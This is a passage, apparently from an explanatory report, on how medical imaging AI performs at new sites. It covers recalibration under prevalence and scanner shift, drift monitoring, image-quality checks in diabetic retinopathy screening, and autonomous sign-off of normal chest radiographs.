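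With two classes, dividing the logits by T = 2 replaces the odds with their square root. A prediction of 95% has odds of 19 to 1, so it falls to 81%. A prediction of 50% stays at 50% at any temperature. Temperature scaling can therefore make predictions less extreme, but it cannot lower all of them, which is what a model needs if its predictions are too high because the disease is rarer at the new hospital.

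### When the disease is rarer or more common

A model's probabilities can become miscalibrated at a new hospital for at least three reasons. The disease may be more or less common there than in the training data, the scanner or its software may produce images that look different, or a shortcut may accompany the disease less often.

A change in prevalence is the easiest to correct. By Bayes' rule, a patient's odds of disease are the product of two numbers. One is the odds before anyone looks at the image, which depend only on prevalence. The other is how many times more often such an image occurs in diseased patients than in healthy ones. If only the prevalence changes, the second number stays the same, so

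new odds = model's odds × [π₂ / (1 − π₂)] / [π₁ / (1 − π₁)]

where π₁ is the prevalence in training and π₂ is the prevalence at the new hospital.

Suppose a model trained at a prevalence of 30% gives a patient a probability of 0.50, which is odds of 1. At a hospital where the prevalence is 5%, the new odds are

1 × (0.05 / 0.95) / (0.30 / 0.70) = 0.123

which is a probability of 0.11. If the hospital left the scores alone and operated on everyone above 10%, it would be operating on patients whose real chance of disease was as low as 1.3%.

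*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examined 30 medical image classification tasks and found that changes in prevalence led to poor calibration, badly chosen thresholds and misleading performance figures. It recommends that hospitals estimate their own prevalence before they recalibrate a model or choose a threshold.

The formula works only if diseased patients' images look the same at both hospitals and healthy patients' images do too. A shortcut can violate that condition. In the invented emergency department described earlier, where nobody had a chest drain yet, the network gave patients with a faint lung sign a 3.2% probability of pneumothorax instead of the correct 13.6%. The formula would not correct that error, because the prevalence was still 5%.

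If the prevalence in the emergency department were 10%, the formula would raise the prediction to 6.6%, but the correct figure would be 25%. At any prevalence, the formula's odds would be too low by a factor of 4.75, because the missing drain would still lower the network's prediction.

The correction can worsen calibration if the hospital infers the prevalence from the model's scores. With no drains in the department, the average score falls to 1.1%, although 5% of patients still have a pneumothorax. A hospital that concluded from the low scores that the disease had become rarer would lower every probability further.

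Hospitals may also define a disease differently, so that the same image is positive at one and negative at another. According to *Causality matters in medical imaging*, there is no clear remedy for this unless researchers know how the definitions differ, and someone may have to relabel some of the images.

### Breast screening on a new scanner

The best evidence about scanner changes comes from breast screening, where a model's scores help decide which women to recall for further tests. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (2023), Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues trained a network to detect cancer on mammograms. The team included researchers from Kheiron Medical Technologies, a maker of breast screening software. They set its threshold at the point where sensitivity equalled specificity on 3,221 British cases from a Hologic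 scanner. They tested the network on about 4,000 cases from each of three other makes of scanner, IMS Giotto, Siemens and GE.

The AUC held up on all three, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed because the scores had shifted and the old threshold now flagged a different share of women.

To correct this without knowing who had cancer, the researchers matched the new scores to the old ones by rank. For example, they replaced a score higher than 90% of the new scanner's scores with the score higher than 90% of the Hologic scanner's. This largely restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity on all three makes. On the Giotto scanner, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, a common summary of the two, rose from 0.30 to 0.65. It barely changed on the other two makes, because the shift in scores had mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other.

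The team reported an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.13 on the reference scanner. On unfamiliar images, ECE was 0.29 before the correction and 0.14 after it. The correction therefore restored calibration to about its level on the reference scanner but did not remove the error already present there. Part of that error may come from a difference in prevalence, since cancer appeared in 22.7% of the training images but only 2.5% of the reference images.

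About 250 cases from the new scanner were enough for a good correction, and a busy screening centre can collect that many in days. In a simulation, the researchers sharpened the images to imitate a software update, and the correction quickly adapted.

The method depends on cancer being about equally common among the women examined on each scanner. If cancer were twice as common at a new site, the correction would still flag roughly the same share of women, because it would adjust for the additional high scores as if the scanner had caused them. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against using the correction automatically when nobody knows why the scores have changed.

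### Commercial and hospital tests

Later studies of mammography products found similar shifts, though most looked at thresholds instead of calibration. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a British regional programme where the vendor's preset threshold would have recalled 48.3% of women, compared with 13.0% after local calibration. A software upgrade on the mammography machines then roughly tripled the recall rate, so the programme needed a separate threshold for each software version.

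Such differences between machines are common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines, most of those in the UK screening programme, and found a range of image-processing versions, settings and dose levels. It did not test how these differences affected AI.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google system at 12 London screening sites without letting it influence care. They had chosen its thresholds using images taken around 2016. When the trial began in late 2023, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Its AUC was still 0.98, the same as in the older data.

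After about two weeks, the researchers raised the thresholds, aiming to keep the system's recall rate within two percentage points of the human reader's. In the next period, the gap was 2.0 points at the first service but 5.3 at the second. Newer machines probably explain part of the shift. In the older data, the system had recalled 10.9% of women examined on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those examined on an older one. But the patient mix and the human readers' behaviour had also changed.

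The team had to rely on recall rates because most cancer outcomes take months or years to emerge. A recall rate can reveal a large number of false alarms within days, but it can't show whether a higher threshold misses more cancers. Rafferty and Rajan kept their chest radiograph thresholds fixed in external tests, arguing that hospitals can rarely recalibrate a model they take from elsewhere. The London trial shows that hospitals can do so, at least with a well-resourced developer on hand.

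Sometimes a new threshold is not enough. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran the commercial product ProFound AI on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three types of machine. It scores each examination from 0 to 100. The table covers the cancers that radiologists had found at screening.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
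| Median score, all women | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, women with these cancers | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Cancers flagged with one threshold for all machines | 60 of 62 | 18 of 20 | 21 of 33 |
| Cancers flagged with a threshold for each machine | 58 of 62 | 18 of 20 | 25 of 33 |

Separate thresholds cut the share of women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, but the product still missed eight of the 33 cancers on the Philips machine. That result is probably optimistic, because Blum and colleagues chose and tested the thresholds on the same women. They suspect that the product's training data included too few Philips images. They also warn that a radiologist who doesn't know that scores are low on this machine might dismiss a cancer.

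With other products, Philips images can have the opposite effect. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, tested three systems on Swedish data. When they set each system's threshold on GE images and applied it to Philips images, the false-positive rate rose by between 63% and 442%. When they set it on Philips images and applied it to GE images, the number of cancers detected fell by between 13% and 33%. A hospital therefore can't use a correction that another hospital worked out for a different product, even if both use the same machines.

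The age of the women in the calibration data also mattered. When Schurz and colleagues set thresholds using younger women with cancer and older women without it, false positives rose by 95% to 160% in the full population.

Some products can use the same threshold on different machines. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* reports specificity of 89.2% to 89.9% and sensitivity of 76.9% to 79.9% across three makes of scanner in the UK. A hospital has to test its own combination of product, machine and software to find out whether it needs a separate threshold.

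### Monitoring without diagnoses

Because diagnoses arrive late, hospitals need a way to notice a change before they can measure its effect. A drift detector compares a batch of recent images with a reference batch, usually from the data that developers used to validate the model. Some detectors compare the model's output scores, and others compare embeddings. A third kind trains a new network to tell the two batches apart. If the network can do so on images it hasn't seen, the batches differ.

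A drift detector could flag the disappearance of chest drains across a whole batch of images, whereas a novelty detector assesses each image separately.

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, compared the three approaches on 130,486 retinal photographs. Their classifier for diabetic eye disease had a sensitivity between 0.50 and 0.79 depending on the patient's ethnicity, so a change in the mix of patients could do real damage. Training a new network worked best overall. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested detectors on 239,235 chest radiographs from a hospital group in Ontario. The number of images the detectors needed depended heavily on the change:

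| Change in the new batch | Images needed from each batch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only retinal photographs too poor to interpret (Koch and colleagues) | 150 | Always detected |
| Only retinal photographs of barely adequate quality (Koch and colleagues) | 1,000 | Always detected |
| Only women's retinal photographs (Koch and colleagues) | 30,500 | Detected 79% of the time |
| A 40% increase in men among chest radiographs (Kore and colleagues) | 4,000 | Statistically significant; not detected with 500 |

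The retinal tests made shifts easier to detect because the new batch contained only one kind of image. In practice, a group's share may rise by only a few percentage points, and Koch and colleagues found that weaker shifts were harder to detect. Kore and colleagues note that a small radiology provider could take months to collect 4,000 chest radiographs.

The Ontario data also included a real change, the arrival of COVID-19 in March 2020. A detector that combined embeddings and output scores flagged it after a delay, while the model's average AUC stayed almost the same. The model may have performed well on the new patients, so the alarm was a reason to investigate rather than proof of harm.

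Detectors also differ in which changes they can find. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) found that output scores were best for detecting a change in prevalence but poor for detecting a change of scanner. With 250 mammography examinations, a score-based detector caught 25% of scanner changes, while most embedding-based detectors caught at least 80%.

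The researchers use this difference to identify the cause of a shift. They estimate the new prevalence from the model's scores, resample the reference batch to match it, and compare the embeddings again. If the embeddings no longer differ, they attribute the shift to prevalence. If the embeddings still differ, the images themselves have changed, and correcting for prevalence alone could make calibration worse. In the emergency department example, the prevalence estimate would be wrong, but comparing the embeddings might still reveal that the images had changed.

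Detectors based on embeddings also raise alarms about harmless changes. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal features of two chest radiograph classifiers without changing any output. A detector that monitored the features raised an alarm in all six tests, while one that monitored the outputs raised none. When the researchers altered the images themselves, such as by blurring or darkening them, the feature detector raised an alarm for 97% of the alterations and the output detector for 52%. Neither detector's alarm rate measures how often patients would be harmed. Both classifiers also fell short of the accuracy the team had required in advance, so the tests are more informative about detectors than about clinical risk.

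Hospitals still have to decide how large a change should trigger an alarm. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends control charts, which plot a measurement over time and raise an alarm when it leaves its normal range. A narrower range catches problems sooner but produces more false alarms.

Drift detectors cannot find a weakness that was already present in the reference data. If a model missed untreated pneumothoraces there, and these patients are just as common at the new hospital, there is no drift to detect.

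### One correction for several groups of patients

With enough local diagnoses, a hospital can correct a model's average probabilities even when a shortcut caused the error. In the emergency department without drains, recalibration on local records would raise the predicted probability of pneumothorax from 3.2% to 13.6%. Confidence in "no pneumothorax" would then fall below 90%, so these patients would be sent to a radiologist under the referral rule.

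That works because the correction applies only to the emergency department. Suppose the hospital instead pools 10,000 emergency patients with 90,000 ward patients who resemble the training population. Of the 18,985 patients with a score of 3.2%, 840 have a pneumothorax, so recalibration raises the score only to 4.4%. The new score is right on average, but confidence is still 95.6%, and the rule triggers no referrals for the 300 emergency patients in this group who have a pneumothorax.

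A hospital can recalibrate the model separately for each department or scanner because its records usually show where and how each image was taken. It can do the same for patients with and without drains only after someone labels the drains.

Even correcting a group's scores separately can't improve a poor ranking within that group, because temperature scaling, the prevalence formula and matching scores by rank all keep its patients in the same order. *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography* calls local recalibration "not optional", but the models in the study lost 0.2 to 0.3 of AUC on unfamiliar data, which none of these corrections could restore.

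In the emergency department, 200 of the 500 patients with a pneumothorax lack the faint lung sign. Their corrected probability of pneumothorax is 2.6%, the same as for every healthy patient without the sign. Although the correction is accurate, the model still classifies all 200 as not having a pneumothorax, with 97.4% confidence.

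## Image-quality checks in diabetic retinopathy screening

As a safeguard, screening programmes for diabetic retinopathy use software to check whether each photograph is good enough to grade before the model makes a diagnosis. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina. Its most severe stage, proliferative retinopathy, often leads to blindness without treatment. Diabetes can also cause macular oedema, a swelling of the central part of the retina.

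### From photograph to referral

In 2018, IDx-DR became the first AI system that US regulators authorized to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. A patient's visit goes as follows:

1. A clinic worker takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the macula (the central retina) and one on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.
2. Within seconds, a quality algorithm checks that the photographs show the right part of the retina and have adequate focus, colour balance and exposure.
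3. If they fail, the algorithm indicates whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, and the worker tries again. If repeated attempts fail, the system recommends drops to dilate the pupil.
4. Once the photographs pass, a separate algorithm looks for signs of disease, such as tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits.
5. Patients with more than mild disease get a referral to an eye specialist. The others should return in a year.

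If the photographs never pass, the system gives no diagnosis, and the programme has to decide what happens to the patient.

The quality check is a form of abstention, but it depends only on the photograph, not on the model's confidence in a diagnosis. It can reject a blurred photograph that the model would have graded correctly, or pass a sharp one that the model will get wrong with 99% confidence. It is narrower than a novelty detector because it detects only a few known faults.

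### The IDx-DR trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR on people with diabetes but no known retinopathy. Abràmoff also led IDx, the company that developed the system. The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites, where ordinary clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Expert photographers took wider, stereoscopic images of the same patients, and a specialist reading centre graded these to provide the reference standard.

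| Measure | Patients | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for more than mild disease | 173 of 198 | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 556 of 621 | 90.7% |
| Patients with usable photographs | 819 of 852 | 96.1% |

The reported sensitivity and specificity come from a statistical model, so they differ slightly from rates calculated from the raw counts. Only 65% of patients completed the imaging process at the first attempt, and 24% needed their pupils dilated to get usable photographs.

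The trial's sensitivity and specificity exclude the 33 patients whose photographs the system rejected, ten of whom had more than mild disease. If a clinic referred all 33, it would catch 183 of the 208 patients with more than mild disease, or 88%. If it referred none, it would catch 173, or 83%, which is below the trial's target of 85%.

### Counting patients without a diagnosis

The effect is much larger when the quality check rejects more people's photographs. Suppose 10,000 people attend screening and 1,000 have disease that needs referral. The check rejects the photographs of 2,000 people, including 300 with the disease. Among the other 8,000, the model finds 665 of the 700 people with the disease and wrongly flags 365 of the 7,300 without it.

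| | Gradable patients only | Everyone, if rejected patients are referred | Everyone, if rejected patients are not referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 665 of 700 (95%) | 965 of 1,000 (96.5%) | 665 of 1,000 (66.5%) |
| Specificity | 6,935 of 7,300 (95%) | 6,935 of 9,000 (77%) | 8,635 of 9,000 (96%) |
| Patients referred | 1,030 | 3,030 | 1,030 |

A programme with a published sensitivity of 95% could therefore catch nearly all the disease or miss a third of it. Referring everyone whose photographs fail the quality check is safer, but here it triples the number of referrals. It also works only if those patients attend. If half of them never saw a specialist, the programme would catch 815 of the 1,000 cases.

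In this example, the disease is more common among rejected patients (15%) than among the rest (8.75%). If the check had rejected patients at random, about 200 of the 2,000 rejected would have had the disease, and sensitivity without referring them would have been 76% instead of 66.5%.

Real rejections are not random either. A cataract clouds the lens, and a small pupil lets in too little light, and both are more common in older people. In an Indian programme that uses a Google system, the quality check rejected photographs from 32.5% of patients over 60 and 14.9% of younger ones, as Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) report in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*. In the IDx-DR trial, 48% of the patients left out of the accuracy analysis had a cloudy lens or one that graders could not assess, compared with 10% of those included. (Some of those left out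 lacked a reference grade instead of usable photographs.)

*Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* cites evidence that half of patients with ungradable images have significant eye disease. That is a good reason to refer them, but it doesn't prove that they have more retinopathy, since the eye disease may be the cataract that spoiled the photograph. In the IDx-DR trial, more than mild diabetic disease was present in 30% of the 33 patients whose images were rejected and 24% of the others, but with so few rejections the difference could easily be due to chance.

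### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how nurses in Thailand used Google's system. Over eight months, the researchers visited 11 clinics to watch screenings and interview the nurses. Before they had the system, nurses sent photographs to a specialist elsewhere and could wait up to ten weeks for a result. The system was meant to give one within ten minutes.

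Google's screening system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or time off work. Some nurses thought the rejected images showed no disease and the referrals were unnecessary. They sometimes lost time retaking or editing photographs.

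The system processed images remotely, so slow internet connections added to the delays. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

The nurses may have been right about some of the rejected images, but people also disagree about image quality. The study of variability among eye care providers found that individual readers called between 3% and 27% of images ungradable. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, an earlier study of Thai images, adjudicators reviewed a sample of cases in which Google's algorithm and local graders disagreed about whether an image was gradable, and sided with the algorithm 71% of the time.

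*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the researchers changed the study's rules in response to what they saw. Eye specialists began to review ungradable images alongside patients' medical records, instead of the system referring these patients automatically. This spared some patients a needless journey, but it meant the process needed human review again.

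Training and equipment also affect how many images fail. In an American comparison that MDedge reported, 42.5% of retinal photographs taken by medical assistants in primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% of those taken by a trained photographer in specialty clinics.

### Seven systems on veterans' photographs

*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) compared seven algorithms on 311,604 retinal images from 23,724 American veterans. Five of the 23 companies invited took part, on condition that the results would not identify them. The images came from routine screening in Seattle and Atlanta, and the researchers included them regardless of quality.

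Human graders judged 16.2% of screening visits in Seattle ungradable, but only 2.5% in Atlanta. The Atlanta site routinely dilated patients' pupils, trained its technicians extensively and retook poor photographs.

Each algorithm gave a single yes-or-no answer for each visit. A "yes" meant that the patient needed a referral because the images either showed retinopathy or were ungradable. Lee and colleagues also counted visits that human graders had called ungradable as needing referral. Measured this way, the algorithms had sensitivities from 51.0% to 85.9% and specificities from 60.4% to 83.7%.

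Of the 8,465 visits that counted as needing referral, 3,861 (46%) were ungradable. An algorithm that found every case of retinopathy but passed every ungradable image as healthy would have had a sensitivity of 54%. The lowest sensitivity, 51%, therefore doesn't mean that an algorithm missed half of the retinopathy. An overly strict quality check could also raise an algorithm's sensitivity without helping it detect more disease.

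The researchers avoided this problem in a second test. Specialists regraded images from 735 visits, and the researchers used only the gradable images to measure sensitivity for the more serious stages. The original human graders had caught every case of moderate or worse disease. Three algorithms did about as well, but one caught only 74.4% of proliferative cases. The published percentage and significance test imply that it missed 11 of 43.

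This is the study's most worrying result for patient safety. Because an "ungradable" result would have counted as a referral, those 11 cases must have passed any quality check the algorithm used. The algorithm then classified eyes with the most advanced stage of retinopathy as healthy. Lee and colleagues had only its yes-or-no outputs, so they could not check its confidence in them.

### Results from India and England

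Google's system has now screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Nurses or technicians there can take up to three photographs of each eye before trying dilation. The programme refers patients if either eye is ungradable or shows macular oedema or at least moderate retinopathy. Brant and colleagues, who included staff of Google and its sister company Verily, checked a random sample of 4,537 patients from 45 sites, using one photograph per patient.

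The system classified 20.9% of the photographs as ungradable for retinopathy, compared with 13.1% for the human graders. Its developers set a strict quality threshold to give the disease model better images. This improves the model's reported accuracy, which covers only gradable photographs, but also increases referrals. The published counts suggest that rejected photographs would account for roughly half of all referrals in the sample.

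Sensitivity for severe or proliferative retinopathy was 97.0%. The system rated four such cases as moderate, but moderate disease also leads to a referral, so none of these patients would have been missed. The sample contained 146 such cases, so the true miss rate could still be as high as about 2%. If macular oedema is included, the programme would have failed to refer 3.7% of patients with sight-threatening disease.

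These results are reassuring for the patients at greatest risk. They may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers used only images on which all three human graders reached consensus, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

Image quality has been a bigger problem for IDx-DR outside its trial. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (2025), it could not analyse the images of 438 of 1,716 patients (25.5%). Another 133 lacked the four photographs it needs, so only 66.7% of patients were eligible for a diagnosis. RetCAD, a competing product, flagged poor images from 7% of the patients but scored them anyway. A clinic using RetCAD would have to decide whether to trust those scores.

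A quality check can also be too lenient. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) tested eight commercial systems on 201,438 visits to a London screening programme that routinely dilates pupils. As in the veterans' study, a positive result could mean either disease or an image the system could not assess. The systems flagged 95.8% to 99.5% of proliferative cases.

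The systems differed far more on images that people could not grade. The published totals imply that human graders called about 5,600 visits ungradable. EyeArt flagged about 96% of these visits, while MONA flagged fewer than 40%. EyeArt also flagged more patients without referable disease (39.8%, compared with 13.5% for MONA), so its result may partly reflect a general tendency to flag more images.

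MONA flagged 76.2% of patients aged 75 or over who had referable disease. When the researchers also counted ungradable visits as cases MONA should have flagged, the figure fell to 59.1%. If the London programme used such a system to decide which images people should check, some older patients could receive an all-clear without anyone having seen their retina properly.

One remedy is to add a test that doesn't depend on the photograph. Rudnicka and colleagues calculated the effect of also sending every patient whose vision was 6/12 or worse to a human grader. The lowest sensitivity among the eight systems would rise from about 84% to 87%, and people would have slightly more images to check.

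The quality check performed even worse in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), a study at an Indian community health centre. Human graders called 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, and 21 of these had cataracts. The AI system rejected only four of the 50, and none of those four had a cataract.

### Sharp photographs that the model misreads

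A good quality check catches blurred or dark images and those that show the wrong part of the retina. It does not prevent errors on sharp photographs of lesions that the model handles badly.

*A multi-center prospective evaluation of THEIA to detect diabetic retinopathy* (2021) reports that THEIA, a New Zealand system, made the wrong referral decision for 11 of 902 patients, all of them false alarms. In five cases, it misclassified hard drusen, small deposits that often come with age, as exudates, the fatty deposits left by leaking blood vessels. In four others, it misclassified other lesions as signs of macular disease.

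Patients with drusen but no diabetic eye disease are a subgroup within the label "no retinopathy", so these errors are a form of hidden stratification. The IDx-DR trial provides weaker evidence of the same problem. The system reported diabetic disease in 13 of 26 patients (50%) with drusen or a related loss of pigment cells, compared with 29% of all patients analysed. However, some of the 13 may have had diabetic disease.

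An unfamiliar camera can cause similar errors even when its images are sharp. D'Amour and colleagues' eye disease networks gave inconsistent results on images from one. But a change of camera doesn't always cause problems. In *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*, an algorithm had an AUC above 0.90 on gradable images from eight types of camera.

Some disease is hard for anyone to see in a photograph. In the IDx-DR trial, scans that measure retinal thickness showed swelling at the centre of the macula in 19 patients. The reading centre's experts, working from photographs, identified it in only six. IDx-DR flagged 16 of the 19 for referral, though it may have been responding to other signs of diabetic disease in the same eyes. The other three patients' photographs passed the quality check, and the system reported to their clinics that it had not detected more than mild disease.

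## Autonomous reporting of normal chest radiographs

IDx-DR issues a result for every patient whose photographs pass its quality check, but software that reports chest radiographs on its own signs off only the films it scores as very likely normal. A radiologist reads the rest. In 2022 ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, became the first product with European class IIb certification for this use, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. Sectra, a medical imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026.

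### From score to signed report

Developers can build such a system from software that detects individual findings. Lunit INSIGHT CXR3, for example, scores each film from 0 to 100 for ten abnormalities. Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, combined these scores into one measure:

normality = 100 − max(a₁, a₂, …, a₁₀)

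where a₁ to a₁₀ are the ten scores. If the highest score on a film is 3, its normality is 97, and a rule that signs off everything above 95 would report it as normal. One high score is enough to send a film to a radiologist. But a disease that raises none of the ten scores leaves the normality high, however obvious the disease is to a person.

Autonomous reporting is a form of selective classification in which the model reports only the radiographs it classifies as normal and abstains on the rest. No radiologist reviews a radiograph that the model classifies as normal with high confidence, so if the model has missed an abnormality, the patient receives an incorrect normal report.

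A very low threshold for disease does not by itself protect hidden subgroups. In the invented population used earlier, a perfectly calibrated network gave a 0.6% probability of pneumothorax to 72,600 patients who had neither a chest drain nor a faint lung sign. A rule that signed off films as normal when the probability was below 1% would clear all of these patients, including 400 with an untreated pneumothorax. Only 0.6% of the sign-offs would be wrong and overall sensitivity would be 92%, but the rule would miss 40% of the patients with an untreated pneumothorax and none of those with a drain.

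### Two Danish studies

Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested a commercial tool in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* identifies the tool as ChestLink. They ran it on existing radiographs of 1,529 adults from four hospitals in the Copenhagen region. Two chest radiologists labelled each radiograph without seeing the tool's result, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers also classified the reports that the hospitals' radiologists had written at the time, excluding 22 that had too little information.

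| | ChestLink | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for any abnormality | 1,090 of 1,100 (99.1%) | 779 of 1,078 (72.3%) |
| Sensitivity for critical abnormalities | 616 of 617 (99.8%) | 558 of 597 (93.5%) |

ChestLink correctly signed off 120 of the 429 normal films (28%), or 7.8% of all films. Among outpatients the rate was 11.6%, according to the Radiological Society of North America's release *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023).

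The comparison with radiologists overstates the software's advantage. ChestLink sent 91% of all films to a radiologist, including 309 normal ones, and any reader who flags that many films will miss few abnormal ones. Radiologists also leave trivial findings out of their reports on purpose, which lowers their sensitivity for "any abnormality" without harming patients. The difference in sensitivity for critical findings is more meaningful.

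ChestLink wrongly reported ten abnormal films as normal. Nine had only minor findings, such as an extra rib or slight wear in the spine. The tenth belonged to a 44-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness, and showed very subtle signs of pneumonia. The hospital had also reported this film as normal, but a CT scan five hours later showed the pneumonia.

The second study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2024), examined how the choice of threshold affects the number and severity of misses. It covered 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals and used a different scoring method, in which the vendor rescaled 85 separate predictions and took the highest. Harrison.ai, which now sells the former Annalise.ai products, lists the study among the evidence for them.

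Two chest radiologists judged 1,231 films "remarkable". The other 730 were normal or had only minor findings from a list the researchers had set in advance. The table shows three possible thresholds, with the number of missed films calculated from the sensitivity.

| Sensitivity | Remarkable films signed off in error | Unremarkable films signed off |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | About 1 of 1,231 | 179 of 730 (24.5%) |
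| 99.0% | About 12 of 1,231 | 344 of 730 (47.1%) |
| 98.0% | About 25 of 1,231 | 385 of 730 (52.7%) |

Lowering sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% nearly doubled the number of correct sign-offs. Lowering it further to 98.0% doubled the number of errors but added only 41 correct sign-offs, a much worse trade-off.

To compare the severity of mistakes, the researchers set the software to the same sensitivity as the hospital reports, 87.2%, so that each missed 158 abnormal films. A chest radiologist then graded the misses without knowing which were the software's. A miss was "critical" if the finding would make the radiologist phone the referring doctor at once, check whether the doctor already knew, or explicitly call for follow-up imaging. The software had 27 critical misses and the reports had 14, a statistically significant difference. The software had fewer insignificant misses, 80 compared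 with 100.

In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Plesner suggests that radiologists make milder mistakes than the software because they interpret a film in light of the patient's clinical situation. Matching radiologists' sensitivity is therefore not a safe standard for autonomous software. In this study, the software needed a sensitivity of at least 95.4% before its critical misses were as rare as those in the radiology reports. All three thresholds in the table reach that sensitivity, but the researchers chose them using the same films they tested them on. A hospital has to fix its threshold in advance, and scores can drift when a scanner or its software changes.

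### Tests in the Netherlands and Britain

Schalekamp and colleagues tested the Lunit product on 1,670 radiographs from two Dutch hospitals. Three chest radiologists sorted the images into five categories, from normal to critical. The researchers compared the vendor's default threshold, which is meant for detecting disease, with a conservative one.

| Category of film | Signed off at the conservative threshold | Signed off at the default threshold | Total films |
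|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 254 | 442 | 479 |
| Clinically irrelevant finding | 45 | 202 | 332 |
| Clinically relevant finding | 11 | 81 | 339 |
| Urgent finding | 4 | 28 | 501 |
| Critical finding | 0 | 0 | 19 |

The conservative threshold would have removed 15% of all radiographs from the radiologists' list, and the default threshold 36%, but with seven times as many urgent misses. A product's default setting can therefore be unsuitable for autonomous use.

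The four urgent misses at the conservative threshold varied in importance. One was a mass beside the left lung root, which CT confirmed. The others were a small patch of possible infection, suspected minor scarring from tuberculosis, and a nodule that earlier and later CT scans showed to be a harmless lymph node. Schalekamp and colleagues suggest that the product missed the mass because it looks for widening only in the upper part of the central chest. If so, the miss came from a gap in the list of findings the product checks for, and changing the threshold would not reliably fix it.

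*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger, year-long test of Annalise CXR at five NHS hospital sites. In this prospective silent trial, the software processed new films as they arrived, but its results did not affect care. It classified 12,422 of 63,083 films as normal. Its sensitivity was 97%, measured against labels that a language-processing program had extracted from radiologists' reports.

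Experts reviewed the films on which the software and the report disagreed, and found 412 labelling errors and 31 clinically significant misses by the software. Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05%, which is 31 out of 63,083 films. But radiologists would still have read four-fifths of those films, and among the films the software would have signed off, the miss rate was 0.25%, or one in 400.

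That is probably a minimum, because the experts reviewed only disagreements and so could not find disease that both the software and the original radiologist had missed, such as the Danish man's pneumonia. The trial is still the best evidence of how such software performs on a hospital's usual mix of patients, since nobody selected the films after the fact.

### ChestLink in use

Most of the figures for ChestLink outside Denmark come from its maker, Oxipit. Oxipit (2022) announced that the software had missed no critical findings among 9,579 primary care films from Oulu, Finland. Oxipit also found that ChestLink could sign off an average of 30% of films across the sites that use its products, ranging from 17% to 47% by type of institution. The high shares are plausible for clinics with many healthy patients, but these percentages do not measure how often the software misses disease.

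A clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, uses ChestLink for preventive check-ups of employees, drivers and people going to work abroad. The clinic performs 110,000 chest examinations a year, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. Oxipit calculates in *ChestLink benefits in preventive health check automation* that the software could report 26% of all the clinic's chest films.

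At Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, validation on about 20,000 films suggested that ChestLink could sign off 15–20% of them with a sensitivity of 99.9%. But Leiden has not moved to autonomous reporting, according to Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows*. A physician still has to validate every result, so the hospital's experience does not show how safe ChestLink would be without that check.

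### Which patients the software misses

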